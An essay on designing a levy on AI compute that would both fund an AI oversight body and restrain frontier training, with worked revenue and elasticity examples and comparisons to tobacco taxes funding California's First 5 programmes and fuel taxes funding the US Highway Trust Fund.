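| Second instrument | Controls frontier training | Raises the required money |
|---|---|---|
| Cap or licence for large runs | Cap or licence | Levy |
| Separate rate above a threshold | High rate | Low rate on other compute |
| Fixed contributions from states | Levy | Contributions, added to the levy's revenue |

Suppose the cap is 20 units, the levy is 50 per unit, and the oversight body's costs rise from 1,000 to 1,100. Raising the levy to 55 covers the costs and leaves training unchanged. Issuing two more permits would also bring revenue to 1,100, but training would exceed its limit. If another official then used the levy to bring training back to 20 units, they would have to raise it from 50 to 60.

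Under a binding cap, the levy no longer reduces training. It collects part of the value of the scarce permits, and is close to the ideal tax for raising revenue because developers buy the same amount of compute with or without it. If demand fell so far that the cap stopped binding, the levy would start to reduce training again, and lose revenue as it did.

The pairing also affects who should be in charge. A safety regulator that wanted 20 units of training and an industry ministry that wanted 30 could not both succeed if each had enough power to control the total. Acocella and his co-authors show that such a conflict has no equilibrium, because one variable cannot take two values. One authority should therefore decide how much frontier training is acceptable, and it needs the technical knowledge to judge the risk. Weitzman says that an executive agency can adjust policy more flexibly than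 a legislature, but may be more likely to give in to special interests.

If the levy funds the oversight body, the body has a financial interest in its own decisions. With a levy of 50, every extra permit it issued would add 50 to its income. If it also set the levy and there were no cap, it would raise the most money at a rate of 40, and developers would train twice as much as the harm justifies. A legislature or finance ministry should therefore set the levy, and the oversight body's income should not rise when it allows more training.

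## What would happen to the base of a compute levy

Cigarettes and petrol are mature markets, so the tax base usually shrinks when a tax on them works. But AI developers have been buying more compute every year, so a levy could keep frontier training well below what it would otherwise have been and still raise more money than the year before. Revenue could fall if the rate were extremely high, if developers stopped training for some other reason, or if they moved their training to places the levy didn't cover.

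### Who wants to tax AI, and what for

Most supporters of a compute tax want either to slow AI down or to pay for a basic income, according to Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer for the future*. In the US Congress, the main aim is to raise revenue. Ron Wyden, the incoming chairman of the Senate Finance Committee, released draft legislation in October 2026 for an excise tax on data centre operators. The tax would pay for assistance to workers, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security, Fair Contributions* (2026).

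An earlier white paper, the Senate Finance Committee Democratic staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026), describes a low single-digit percentage tax on operators' gross receipts. The staff want steady revenue and expect data centre construction to continue. The draft leaves the rate open but makes it higher for data centres that serve hyperscalers, the companies with the largest computing networks, according to Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026). Another Democratic senator, Ruben Gallego, has proposed 10%. Elizabeth Warren wants a tax that grows with a data centre's size and energy use, according to Jacobs's *Elizabeth Warren wants to tax AI data centers as power bills climb*. The law firm Akin thinks Congress is more likely to remove data centres' existing tax breaks than to pass Wyden's whole package. Its *Why New Data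 Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026) calls the tax breaks easy political targets.

In August, Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced a bill in the House of Representatives to tax large AI companies and create jobs with the money, according to his office's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). In The American Prospect, Casar called for a tax "both to slow down job loss and to fund a jobs program". The bill would tax tokens, the units of text in which AI companies measure use. According to PolicyRisk, the rates start at 2% on tokens and 3% on transactions. They rise automatically with unemployment, as Osmonbekov (2026) reports for Fortune.

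The two purposes of Casar's tax, preventing layoffs and paying for jobs, are more compatible than those of a levy for AI oversight. If his tax prevents layoffs, the rate stays low and it raises less money, but fewer people need the jobs it pays for. An oversight levy would also raise less money if training slowed, but the cost of overseeing AI would not necessarily fall.

Proposals to slow AI come mostly from people worried about catastrophic risks. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends a hard cap on the compute that AI companies use for research and development, and a progressive tax below the cap. A separate limit on single training runs would make evasion harder. A reader of *Data Taxation* suggested charging only for models near or above the size of the largest existing one, and charging more for larger models.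 The charge would fall on frontier developers, and the threshold would rise as they advanced.

Others would limit or monitor compute internationally. The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) takes carbon markets as a model and compute as the quantity to measure. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes an international agency to harmonise and monitor national rules based on compute, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities.

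Nobody appears to have worked out in detail a compute levy that would both fund oversight and curb frontier training. *Data Taxation* comes close, but it proposes taxing data instead of compute.

### The case against taxing compute

The main economic objection to a compute levy is that companies use compute to produce other things. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, treat a compute tax as a tax on capital, because companies can build more data centres and chips if the return is high enough. Taxing that return discourages them from investing. As long as humans remain the main consumers, Korinek and Lockwood would rather tax the AI services that people buy for themselves and exempt business use and AI development.

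Their argument draws on a result that Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees published in 1971. Suppose a drug company can screen a set of compounds with $100 of compute or $110 of laboratory work, so it chooses compute. A 20% levy raises the cost of compute to $120, and the company switches to the laboratory. Society spends $10 more on the same result, and the treasury collects nothing. A tax on the finished drug would raise money without changing how the company screens compounds. Diamond and Mirrlees showed that a government should generally avoid distorting production in this way, provided it can tax final goods freely and no large untaxed profits remain.

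The result does not apply to a tax that corrects a harm. Suppose the $100 of compute also does $15 of harm to other people, so that its full cost is $115. Pigou's levy of $15 makes the company switch to the laboratory, and this time the switch saves society $5. Korinek and Lockwood set corrective taxes aside at the start, mentioning existential risks (threats to humanity's survival) as one of the harms a tax might address. They recommend taxing harmful side effects in general but expect such taxes to raise only limited revenue.

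However, the corrective argument justifies a levy only up to the amount of harm. If the compute caused $5 of harm, a levy of $20 would still lead the company to use the laboratory instead, and society would lose a net $5.

Some opponents doubt that compute does net harm. In Economic Forces' *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht argues that compute may benefit outsiders. Chip makers may learn to produce more cheaply as they sell more, and other industries may build on what AI makes possible. If those benefits outweighed the harms, Pigou's rule would imply a subsidy, though Albrecht is wary of such arguments and does not recommend one. The benefits he describes come from computing in general, so they would not rule out a levy on a small, dangerous part of it, but supporters would have to show that frontier training is that part.

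The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, argues in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* that a levy would slow productivity growth and drive investment abroad. It also disputes that governments need a compute tax to replace lost taxes on wages. It calculates that labour's share of national income would have to fall by five percentage points in a single year before tax revenue declined. That is a strong reply to people who want a compute tax to fund the whole government, but it has little bearing on a levy to fund a small oversight body.

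Critics also argue that a compute tax would raise too little. Albrecht quotes Korinek as expecting "a little bit of money", and points out that paying for a basic income from such a narrow base would take enormous rates. What counts as a little depends on what the money is for. AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership* (2026) describes a fund that would pay every American more than $1,000 a year, at a cost of about $350 billion. An oversight body with a budget of $0.5 billion would need one seven-hundredth of that. (Senator Sanders would finance his fund with a one-time 50% tax on the stock of large AI companies, so it would not depend on how much compute they bought.)

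### A base that is still growing

The amount of tobacco taxed in Australia fell by about 73% in three years, and Britain's fuel duty base will largely disappear as drivers buy electric cars. By contrast, the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train the largest AI models was growing by a factor of four to five each year.

Suppose developers do 100 units of training this year and would do 500 next year if the levy per unit stayed the same, but the government raises it. Revenue can fall below this year's level only if the increase removes more than 80% of next year's training, and even then the higher rate may make up the difference. If the increase removes half, developers still do 250 units and revenue more than doubles.

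Whether this counts as success depends on the target. Training would be half of what it would have been without the levy, but still two and a half times its level before the levy. To hold training at 100 units, a government would have to remove 80% of the training that would otherwise take place in the first year, 96% in the second and 99.2% in the third.

Revenue need not fall even if the levy stops training from growing. Suppose each unit of training costs $1 billion before the levy, demand grows fivefold each year at every price, and a levy of 100% would always bring training to zero. If demand falls in a straight line as the levy rises, the levy that keeps training at 100 units is 80% in the first year, 96% in the second and 99.2% in the third. Revenue rises from $80 billion to $96 billion and then to $99.2 billion, because the rate goes up while the amount of training stays the same.

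The growth will not last forever. Developers may run short of chips, electricity or money, and more efficient algorithms may let them train an equally capable model with fewer operations. If demand for compute stopped growing, a higher levy would shrink the base much as a higher tax shrinks the market for cigarettes. Epoch's estimate describes the largest models, so total training may have grown at a different pace.

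### Counting operations, chips or dollars

The base of a compute levy would grow faster if the levy were charged on operations rather than on spending, because developers get more operations for each dollar as chips improve.

Suppose that a unit of training costs $1 and the levy is 10 cents. If the cost halves every year, it falls to about 6 cents after four years. A fixed levy of 10 cents is then 160% of the cost, even though Congress has not changed the rate. By contrast, a levy set at 10% of spending falls to about 0.6 cents a unit.

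| What the levy counts | What happens as chips get faster and cheaper |
|---|---|
| Operations, at a fixed charge | The charge takes a growing share of the cost |
| Chips, at a fixed charge | The charge per operation falls, and developers have a reason to buy fewer, faster chips |
| Dollars, at a percentage | The share of the cost stays the same, and the charge per operation falls |
| Electricity, at a fixed charge | The charge per operation falls as chips use less power |

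The same problem affects taxes on AI use. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, relays a claim that token prices have fallen about 200-fold a year for two years. At that rate, a fixed charge equal to 1% of a token's price would equal 200% of it a year later. Casar's bill avoids this by using percentages. According to Common Dreams, he expects revenue to grow as people use more AI. But if prices kept falling at that rate, token use would have to grow 200-fold each year for a percentage tax on tokens to raise the same sum.

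The available figures cover all computing, not just AI. Democratic staff of the Senate Finance Committee put hyperscalers' spending on data centres at roughly $700 billion in 2026. According to the World Economic Forum, the world's data centres used about 415 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2024 and could use more than 945 billion by 2030. That would be growth of about 15% a year, far below the growth in operations. A charge on that electricity would fall on video streaming and email as well as frontier training.

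### How close to a halt training would have to come

Suppose developers would spend $100 billion a year on frontier training without a levy, and the oversight body needs $0.5 billion. The levy is a percentage of what developers spend on training before tax.

If the elasticity is 2 at every price, a levy of 100% doubles the price and cuts spending to a quarter. In general, with a levy of t (1 for 100%),

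spending left = $100 billion ÷ (1 + t)²

and revenue is t times that. The table compares this with a straight-line demand curve on which training stops altogether at a levy of 100%. All amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Levy | Spending left, elasticity 2 | Revenue, elasticity 2 | Spending left, straight line | Revenue, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99.0 | 0.50 | 99.5 | 0.50 |
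| 10% | 82.6 | 8.3 | 90 | 9 |
| 50% | 44.4 | 22.2 | 50 | 25 |
| 99% | 25.3 | 25.0 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 100% | 25 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 900% | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

A levy of about 0.5% pays for the oversight body and reduces training by 1% or less. Much higher rates also pay for it. With an elasticity of 2, a 900% levy reduces training by 99% and still raises 18 times the body's budget. If training instead falls in a straight line as the levy rises, a 99% levy reduces it by 99% and raises almost twice the budget.

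The levy cannot fund the body if taxable training spending falls below the body's budget divided by the levy rate. With a budget of $0.5 billion, the body needs $0.5 billion of taxable spending at a rate of 100%, and $5 billion at 10%. A high rate can therefore make up for a very small base, but only if developers will pay it. The next table shows how much training spending is left when rising rates push revenue down to $0.5 billion.

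| How developers respond | Levy at that point | Training left |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of 2 at every price | About 19,800% | $2.5 million |
| Straight line, no training at a levy of 100% | 99.5% | $0.5 billion |
| Straight line, no training at a levy of 10% | 9.5% | $5.3 billion |
| Straight line, no training at a levy of 2% | 1% | $50 billion |

On the first two assumptions, the levy fails to fund the body only if training falls by at least 99.5%. The first result extrapolates far beyond anything that could happen, since nobody could train a frontier model for $2.5 million. But in the last row, where all developers would give up or leave at a levy of 2%, the levy can raise at most $0.5 billion, and half of the training has gone by the time it does.

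With a larger budget, training could not fall as far before the levy raised too little. If the body needed $10 billion, the levy on the straight line that ends at 100% would no longer raise enough once training had fallen by 89%. Both results also assume that the levy causes the fall. If training fell by 90% for another reason while the levy stayed at 0.5%, revenue would drop to $0.05 billion, a tenth of what the body needs.

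The elasticity of 2 is an illustration. Albrecht and ITIF both expect developers to respond strongly to a levy, but neither gives a measured elasticity for frontier training. The proposals in Congress have not become law, so economists have no tax increase to study as they did with cigarette taxes in American states. Even a good estimate from a small levy would be a poor guide to the effect of a 100% levy.

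The effect of the levy also depends on who bears it. Korinek and Lockwood note that governments can tax monopoly profits without discouraging production. If chip makers with large profits cut their prices when the levy came in, developers would pay only part of it. The levy would then raise money but slow training less than the table suggests.

### Few payers and large training runs

Smooth demand curves suit a market with millions of smokers, each of whom can smoke one cigarette fewer. But only a few firms develop frontier AI, and they can't usefully buy half of a training run that needs to be a certain size.

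Suppose five developers each plan to spend $20 billion on training, and each will cancel its whole programme if the levy goes above its own limit. The limits are 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. A levy of 60% leaves three payers and raises $36 billion. At 61%, one of them drops out and revenue falls by about a third, to $24.4 billion. At 100%, a single company pays $20 billion, and the levy raises nothing if that company cancels too. With so few payers, a developer can also bargain for a lower rate by threatening to cancel a run.

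Developers can pause training for reasons unrelated to tax, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. It delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, the Associated Press reported a wider pause at OpenAI that covered training of its latest models.

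If a developer trains at a steady pace, a complete two-week pause removes about 4% of its training for the year. The effect on revenue again depends on the unit the levy charges for. A charge per operation raises nothing from an idle chip, while a charge on spending may keep raising money because the developer still pays for its data centre. If the developer uses the chips to answer customers' queries during the pause, a levy on all compute still raises money, but a levy on training alone does not.

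### Moving abroad

Both purposes fail if training moves to a country without a levy. Albrecht expects an American levy to push training runs to Canada or the Gulf states. ITIF reports that AI firms are already looking for data centre sites abroad because of opposition at home, and names Brazil and Mexico as popular destinations. According to PYMNTS, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo has warned that heavy taxation could drive AI development overseas.

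These warnings concern heavy taxes more than light ones. Suppose moving abroad adds 15% to the cost of training, so developers stay if the levy is 15% or less. With an elasticity of 2, a 15% levy cuts training by about 24% and raises $11.3 billion, over 20 times the assumed budget. Just above that rate, everyone leaves and revenue drops to zero. The threat of relocation would therefore rule out a levy high enough to halve training long before it endangered a small levy to pay for inspectors. If moving added only 0.4% to the cost, even the 0.5% levy would fail.

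Governments could make it less attractive to move compute elsewhere. Democratic staff on the Senate Finance Committee have left open how to treat foreign data centres that serve American customers, and want to consider how far other barriers already keep companies from using them. For data centres in space, the staff would tax services sold to American customers and, if necessary, withhold the tax from the customers' payments. This kind of rule works for services but is harder to apply to training, because a developer that trains its own model abroad has no sale to tax until it releases the model.

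Belfield suggests a broader solution, an agreement that would let states import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their regulation of frontier AI. If certification required a levy, developers would have fewer places to move to avoid it. But the agreement would need the support of the countries that make the chips.

### A narrow base or a broad one

A narrow levy on frontier training discourages the activity that supporters worry about most, but its revenue depends on the plans of a few companies. A broad levy on computing raises steadier revenue but barely affects frontier training. Raising $0.5 billion from hyperscalers' $700 billion of spending, for example, would take a rate of only about 0.07%. If frontier training accounted for $100 billion of that spending and stopped completely, a levy on frontier training alone would raise nothing, while the broad levy would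 still raise about $0.43 billion, one seventh less than before.

Spending on construction may be less steady than this suggests, because companies build data centres partly to train new models. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic staff would avoid some of that risk by taxing gross receipts, which continue after a data centre opens. But operators would owe the tax even if they made no profit. For an operator with a 5% profit margin, a 3% tax would take 60% of the profit unless customers paid more. The Cato Institute's *Senator Wyden’s Data Center Tax Bill Mistakes REITs for an AI Subsidy* claims that even a low single-digit rate could push total taxes above 100% of profits in some parts of the country. The effect would be smaller if operators could pass the tax on to customers, which seems likely while demand for computing exceeds supply.

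Tokens are another broad tax base. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of token taxes, proposes collecting them where companies sell AI services. The base would grow with AI use and would not depend on the next large training run, but training would go untaxed. The tax might still slow training a little by making finished models less profitable. Proposals differ on which users should pay. Korinek and Lockwood would exempt businesses, while Tom Steyer's campaign told Bloomberg Tax that his tax would apply to large-scale corporate use and exempt consumers (*Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*).

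Every tax base needs a definition that companies can't easily avoid. Albrecht expects developers to relabel their compute if the definition is narrow, and a broad definition to cover everything with a processor. Training and ordinary use run on similar chips, so a government that taxed only training would need to know what each data centre was doing. A government that taxed all computing would need less information, but it would still have to deal with companies that own the data centres they use, because when a developer trains a model on its own chips there is no sale and so there are no receipts.

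The Senate Finance Committee Democratic staff would handle this by estimating receipts from costs. They would add yearly expenses, such as wages and electricity, to part of the cost of buildings and equipment, then add a typical profit margin. The operator would pay tax on this estimate or on its actual receipts, whichever was greater. For example, if a developer's own data centre had $10 billion of relevant costs and the rules assumed a 10% margin, its estimated receipts would be $11 billion. A 2% tax would raise $220 million even if the developer sold nothing.

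The staff suggest applying this rule to operators with more than $25 billion of data centre assets, and to data centres that mostly serve a customer spending at least $2 billion a year on such services. Thresholds like these would cover the largest AI developers but not a company's small IT department. They would not separate frontier training from other computing, so a government that wanted to slow frontier training would still need to set a higher rate or a limit for it.

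## Keeping an oversight body funded when the levy shrinks

A 0.5% levy on frontier training could pay for an oversight body as long as developers keep training. If they all stopped, the levy would raise nothing, but the inspectors would still have most of their work to do.

During a halt on training, data centres would still answer customers' queries with chips that can also train models, so inspectors would need to confirm that no centre was training in secret. The number of sites to check depends on the number of chips, which a halt does not change. A halt also makes cheating more rewarding, because a developer that trained secretly would pull ahead of rivals that had stopped.

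Suppose that $0.1 billion of the assumed budget of $0.5 billion pays for testing new models and the rest for monitoring data centres. A halt would save at most $0.1 billion in costs and remove all $0.5 billion of revenue. If inspections to verify the halt cost another $0.2 billion, the body would need $0.6 billion, more than before. The split is invented, but whenever most of the work is monitoring, a halt would cause costs to fall little or even rise.

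### Early childhood programmes that live on tobacco

In 1998 California's voters approved Proposition 10, which put a 50-cent tax on a pack of cigarettes and reserved the money for children up to age five. A state commission gets 20%, and 58 county commissions share the rest according to the number of births in each county. These commissions, known together as First 5, lose income when people smoke less, even if there are just as many young children to serve.

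The peak in the table is from CalMatters (2023), a Californian news site, and the later figures are from First 5 California's *Financial Update* (2022) and *2024-25 Annual Report*.

| Financial year | First 5 revenue ($ million) |
|---|---|
| 1999–2000 | about 690 |
| 2011–12 | 467 |
| 2015–16 | 427 |
| 2018–19 | 337 |
| 2019–20 | 403 |
| 2024–25 | 268 |

Revenue fell by about 61% in 25 years, even before adjusting for inflation, mostly because the tax base shrank. According to The Columbian's *Programs at risk as taxes from smokers drop*, the number of packets taxed in California fell from about 1.5 billion in 1998 to under 550 million in 2022.

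The need for the money fell too, but by less. Births in California dropped from about 502,000 in 2011 to 400,000 in 2023, according to figures published by the First 5 Commission of San Diego. Revenue per birth still fell from about $930 to $670.

California first responded with another tobacco tax increase, which voters approved in 2016 as Proposition 56. The increase was bound to reduce sales and therefore First 5's revenue, so *Revenue and Taxation Code section 30130.54* requires the state to make up that loss from the new tax. The transfer was unusually large in 2019–20, which explains the jump in the table. But it covers only the revenue lost because of the new tax, and it comes from the same shrinking base. The state's cigarette tax revenue doubled to $1.88 billion in 2017–18 but had fallen to $1.14 billion six years later. First 5 San Diego's *Financial Spending Plan* (2026) shows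 the county's share of the transfer falling from $6.6 million in 2020–21 to a projected $4.3 million in 2029–30.

A ban on most flavoured tobacco, which voters upheld in November 2022, made the decline steeper. Before the ban took effect, the state commission was planning on revenue of $369 million for 2024–25. Actual revenue was 27% lower, even though by then it included money from a tax on e-cigarettes.

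The counties then had to cut services. CalMatters reports that Stanislaus County ended a support programme for pregnant women and new mothers, after earlier cuts to dental services and help for foster children. Orange County reduced funding for shelters for families with young children. At state level, a home-visiting programme ended in June 2025. The commissions also looked for other money. A grand jury in Kern County suggested higher taxes on alcohol. The First 5 Association of California's *California's First 5 Leaders at State Capitol Advocating for Early Childhood Investments* describes a request to the state for a one-time $100 million.

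### Roads, and bonds backed by smokers

The Highway Trust Fund pays for federal roads and public transport mainly out of fuel taxes. Congress has transferred $272 billion to it from general revenue since 2008, according to The Bond Buyer's *Despite user fees, surface transportation bill deepens Highway Trust Fund deficit*. It has not raised the tax on a gallon of petrol since 1993, nor has it cut spending to match fuel tax revenue.

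The Highway Trust Fund has separate accounts for highways and transit. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Closing the Trust Fund Gap by Reducing Federal Spending* (2026) gives the CBO's February 2026 projections for the highway account.

| Fiscal year | Spending ($ billion) | Balance at end of year ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 61.8 | 36.4 |
| 2027 | 63.6 | 14.5 |
| 2028 | 65.0 | −8.8 |
| 2029 | 65.2 | −31.9 |
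| 2030 | 65.3 | −54.6 |
| 2031 | 65.6 | −77.2 |

From 2027 the account's income covers only about two thirds of its spending, so its balance falls by about $22–23 billion a year. CBO's *Highway Trust Fund* (2026) points out that the law does not allow the fund to go into debt, so the negative balances show how much money Congress would have to find or how much spending it would have to cut.

This gap comes mainly from Congress spending far more than a tax frozen for three decades brings in, not from electric cars. In early 2025 the CBO expected fuel tax revenue to fall from $44.2 billion in 2026 to just under $38 billion in 2035, according to Transportation for America's *New CBO projection accounting for Trump administration policies shows Americans will pay* (2026). By February 2026, after changes in federal policy, it expected the fund's tax receipts to grow by 1.1% a year, according to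 Eno Transportation Weekly's *Week of February 9, 2026* (2026), but the fund is still short of money.

A bill in the House of Representatives would add a yearly fee on electric cars. The Bond Buyer reports that the fee would raise less than $3 billion over the bill's five years, and that the two accounts would still be short by a combined $148 billion at the end of 2031. At $0.5 billion a year, $148 billion would fund the oversight body for almost 300 years. A rich country can clearly afford to rescue such a body, but the inspectors would depend on Congress choosing to do it.

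American states dealt with falling tobacco money in a third way, by selling it in advance. In 1998 most of them settled lawsuits against the large cigarette makers in return for yearly payments that shrink as cigarette sales do. Many states and counties then sold bonds to be repaid from these payments. This gave them cash at once and left investors with much of the risk that people would smoke less.

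Suppose next year's payment is 100 and investors want a return of 5%. If they expect payments to fall by 3% a year, the stream is worth 100 ÷ (0.05 + 0.03), or 1,250. If payments instead fall by 6% a year, the stream is worth only about 909. The state keeps the 1,250 that investors paid, and they bear the loss unless the state has promised to cover it.

An oversight body could sell bonds backed by a compute levy in the same way. Investors would demand high interest, because a handful of developers would pay the entire levy and a government could stop their training at any time. Investors might also demand a promise that the government would not stop the training, which an oversight body could never accept.

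### Whether dependence protects the taxed activity

In *Taxing tobacco into illegality*, a paper for the Centre for Independent Studies, Davidson (2025) argues that Australia's federal government has reason to tax tobacco too much and to spend too little on enforcement. It sets the excise and keeps the revenue, while the states run the hospitals and police that deal with smoking and the illegal trade. This differs from the common worry that a government will protect a harmful activity it depends on for revenue. Davidson notes that the federal government gave the states A$40 million over two years to fight the illegal trade, about as much as criminals reportedly earn from it in three days. He proposes making whichever government sets the tax pay for the costs it creates.

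This explains the 2010s, when each increase brought in more money, better than it explains the 2020s. The Australian government loses about A$1.50 in excise each time a smoker replaces a legal cigarette with an illegal one, so if it cared only about revenue, it would have responded to the collapse in receipts by cutting the tax or policing illegal sales much harder. It kept raising the tax until 2025. Davidson also reports an objection from Simon Chapman, a public health researcher, that illegal tobacco was widespread before the steep increases and is common in countries with low taxes.

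There is some evidence for the more familiar worry, that governments which depend on an industry's payments will protect it. In 2003 an Illinois court ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal against a fraud verdict. The company warned that it might be unable to make its next settlement payment to the states, and attorneys general from many states asked for a smaller bond. They had sued the tobacco industry a few years earlier, but the settlement gave them a financial reason to keep one of its largest companies solvent.

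California's legislature banned flavoured tobacco, and voters upheld the ban, although officials had forecast that it would reduce tobacco revenue. The First 5 commissions complained about their budgets, but the state commission still pays for programmes that help people quit smoking. Its annual report attributes the fall in revenue to a public health success.

However, the First 5 commissions do not regulate tobacco, and the legislature that banned flavours did not have to close any county's shelters. California's experience shows that lawmakers will restrict an activity when someone else bears the loss, but it is little evidence of how a regulator would behave if its own funding were at stake. An AI oversight body funded by a few developers would be closer to the states in the Illinois case. If five companies each paid $0.1 billion, a penalty that bankrupted one of them would cost the body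 a fifth of its income.

### Resetting the rate every year

One way to protect the budget is to fix the amount the levy must collect and let the rate change. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, adjusts its fee on share sales so that the proceeds match the budget Congress has approved. In recent years the fee has stayed below $30 per million dollars of shares sold, which is low enough that the commission can increase it after a year of low trading without driving traders away.

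A levy on frontier training could work the same way while the base is large. The next table uses the straight-line demand from the last section, in which training stops at a levy of 100%. If developers would spend A on training without a levy, they spend A × (1 − t) at a levy rate of t, and the levy raises A × t × (1 − t).

| Spending without a levy ($ billion) | Rate needed to raise $0.5 billion | Spending left ($ billion) |
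|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5% | 99.5 |
| 10 | 5.3% | 9.5 |
| 5 | 11.3% | 4.4 |
| 2.5 | 27.6% | 1.8 |
| 2 | 50% | 1.0 |
| Less than 2 | No rate is enough | – |

The rate rises slowly at first and then very fast, because each increase reduces the spending the levy is charged on. Revenue can never exceed a quarter of A, so if A is below $2 billion, resetting the rate can't raise enough to fund the body. If the elasticity is 2 at every price, the maximum revenue is still a quarter of A, but it is reached at a rate of 100%.

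Officials might not notice that they had passed this point. Suppose that A drops to $1.5 billion and they set each year's rate by dividing the budget by the previous year's spending. The first rate is 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or 33%. Spending falls to $1 billion, so the next rate is 50%. The third is 67%, and the fourth is 100%, which ends training. In each of the first three years, the levy raises between $0.33 billion and $0.38 billion, less than the $0.5 billion budget.

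The reset would also be unfair to the last payers. If five developers pay $0.1 billion each and four of them pause, the fifth owes the full $0.5 billion. Its rate would depend on how many rivals had stopped, regardless of how dangerous its model was. Some supporters of a levy might still welcome the increase, since it would discourage the one company still training.

When training grows, resetting the rate works against the levy's corrective purpose. If developers wanted to spend $500 billion, a rate of about 0.1% would cover the budget. The levy would therefore be weakest in a boom, when the government would most want to restrain training.

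The required rate can climb quickly even where demand is fairly inelastic, as First 5 shows. To raise $690 million again from 550 million packets, California would need a tax of about $1.25 a packet for First 5 alone, two and a half times the present rate. The tax would have to be higher still once some smokers bought fewer packets because of the increase.

### Saving while revenue is high

The body could instead set aside money in good years. San Diego's First 5 commission had $73.3 million in reserve in June 2016, enough for nearly two years of spending. It spent more than it received in eight of the next nine years, and by June 2025 it had $19.3 million left. It expects the reserve to fall to $11.6 million by mid-2026 and then decline more slowly.

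The reserve gave San Diego nine years to adjust, but it could not make up for a permanent loss of income. First 5 OC's *Audited Financial Statements* (2026) describes an Orange County plan that combines yearly budget cuts with money from reserves. When revenue is in permanent decline, this is a better use of savings because it spreads the cuts over several years instead of postponing them.

A pause in AI training is different because training may resume. The size of the reserve determines how long the body can keep paying its inspectors during a pause. The table assumes that the levy raises nothing, the body spends $0.5 billion at the end of each year, and its reserve earns 4% a year after inflation.

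| Savings at the start of the halt | How long they last |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | About 2 years |
| $2 billion | Between 4 and 5 years |
| $5 billion | 13 years |
| $10 billion | About 41 years |
| $12.5 billion | Indefinitely |

In the last row the reserve is an endowment, a fund large enough to pay the whole budget out of its returns. The amount needed is the yearly budget divided by the real return: 0.5 ÷ 0.04 = 12.5.

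A levy of 0.5% would never build such an endowment, because it would only just cover the running costs. Under the last section's assumptions, a 10% levy on $100 billion of training would raise $8–9 billion a year and fill the endowment within two years. After that the inspectorate would no longer need the levy, so the government could set the rate according to the harm alone, or stop training altogether, without closing the inspectorate.

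The size of the fund needed depends heavily on the return. At 2% the fund would need $25 billion, and at 3% it would need $16.7 billion. It would also need $16.7 billion at 4% if the body's costs grew by 1% a year faster than inflation, which is plausible for an employer that competes with AI companies for staff. Early losses would do lasting damage. If markets fell by a fifth in the first year, a $12.5 billion fund would drop to $10 billion, and a 4% return would then cover only $0.4 billion a year.

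If the fund held many shares in AI companies and chip makers, a halt in training would cut its value just when levy revenue stopped. The inspectors would also have a stake in the success of the companies they inspect. A fund of government bonds would avoid both problems, but it would probably earn less and so have to be larger.

A legislature might also object to giving up control. Marron and Morris (2016), in *How Should Governments Use Revenue from Corrective Taxes*, warn that bypassing the ordinary budget process can leave money in inefficient programmes, because nobody has to compare them with other priorities. An endowment would bypass that process permanently. This would protect inspectors from a government that wants to silence them, but also shield a body that does its job badly. A government short of money would also be tempted to take from a large fund.

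### A guarantee from states

States could promise to cover any shortfall in levy revenue. If the levy brought in $0.3 billion, they would add $0.2 billion, and during a complete halt they would pay all $0.5 billion. Split equally among 20 states, the $0.5 billion would come to $25 million each.

How well this works depends on whether payment is automatic. The Highway Trust Fund has no such guarantee, so Congress has had to approve each rescue. The new House bill would require another $150 billion from the general fund through 2031, according to the Congressional Budget Office estimate reported in Eno Center for Transportation's *CBO Says House Surface Bill Needs $150B GF Transfer Through 2031*. Lawmakers have always paid so far, because voters everywhere use roads. An AI inspectorate would have far fewer supporters, and developers and their investors might lobby hardest against it during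 a halt in training.

California's tobacco law comes closer to a guarantee, since the state has to make the transfer whether or not the legislature supports First 5 that year. But the money comes from another tobacco tax. States that guarantee an AI oversight body's funding should pay for it from general taxation rather than a second charge on compute, which could shrink at the same time as the first.

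Money can arrive late even when it is legally owed, particularly from foreign governments that no court can force to pay. A reserve of $1 billion would give the body about two years to collect what it was owed, so the guarantee and a modest reserve work better together than either alone. The states would also have to agree on the budget in advance. Otherwise the body could spend more and bill them for it, or the states could keep the levy too low and rely on each other to cover the shortfall.

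### Using the levy only to start

The last option is to treat the levy as temporary. It would cover the cost of hiring the first inspectors and equipping their laboratories, and ordinary taxes would fund the oversight body from a date set in the law.

First 5 California describes Proposition 10 as "seed money". It says that developmental screening and the state's free pre-school year for four-year-olds would not exist in their present form without First 5, and that these services now reach children through the wider health and education systems. This is the agency's own account, and the state might have created some of them anyway. But services with other funding are no longer at risk from falling cigarette sales, unlike the county programmes that First 5 still pays for itself.

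No law required anyone to take over those programmes, and the counties' ability to find new money varied widely. Tobacco tax makes up about 73% of First 5's budget across the state. It provides almost all of the budget in Kern County, while Monterey County gets nearly 40% of its funding from grants and philanthropy. The director in Stanislaus County told CalMatters that when he worked in Santa Clara County he could ask Google or Apple for what he needed and would usually get it. An AI oversight body that ran short could hardly ask for money from the companies it inspects.
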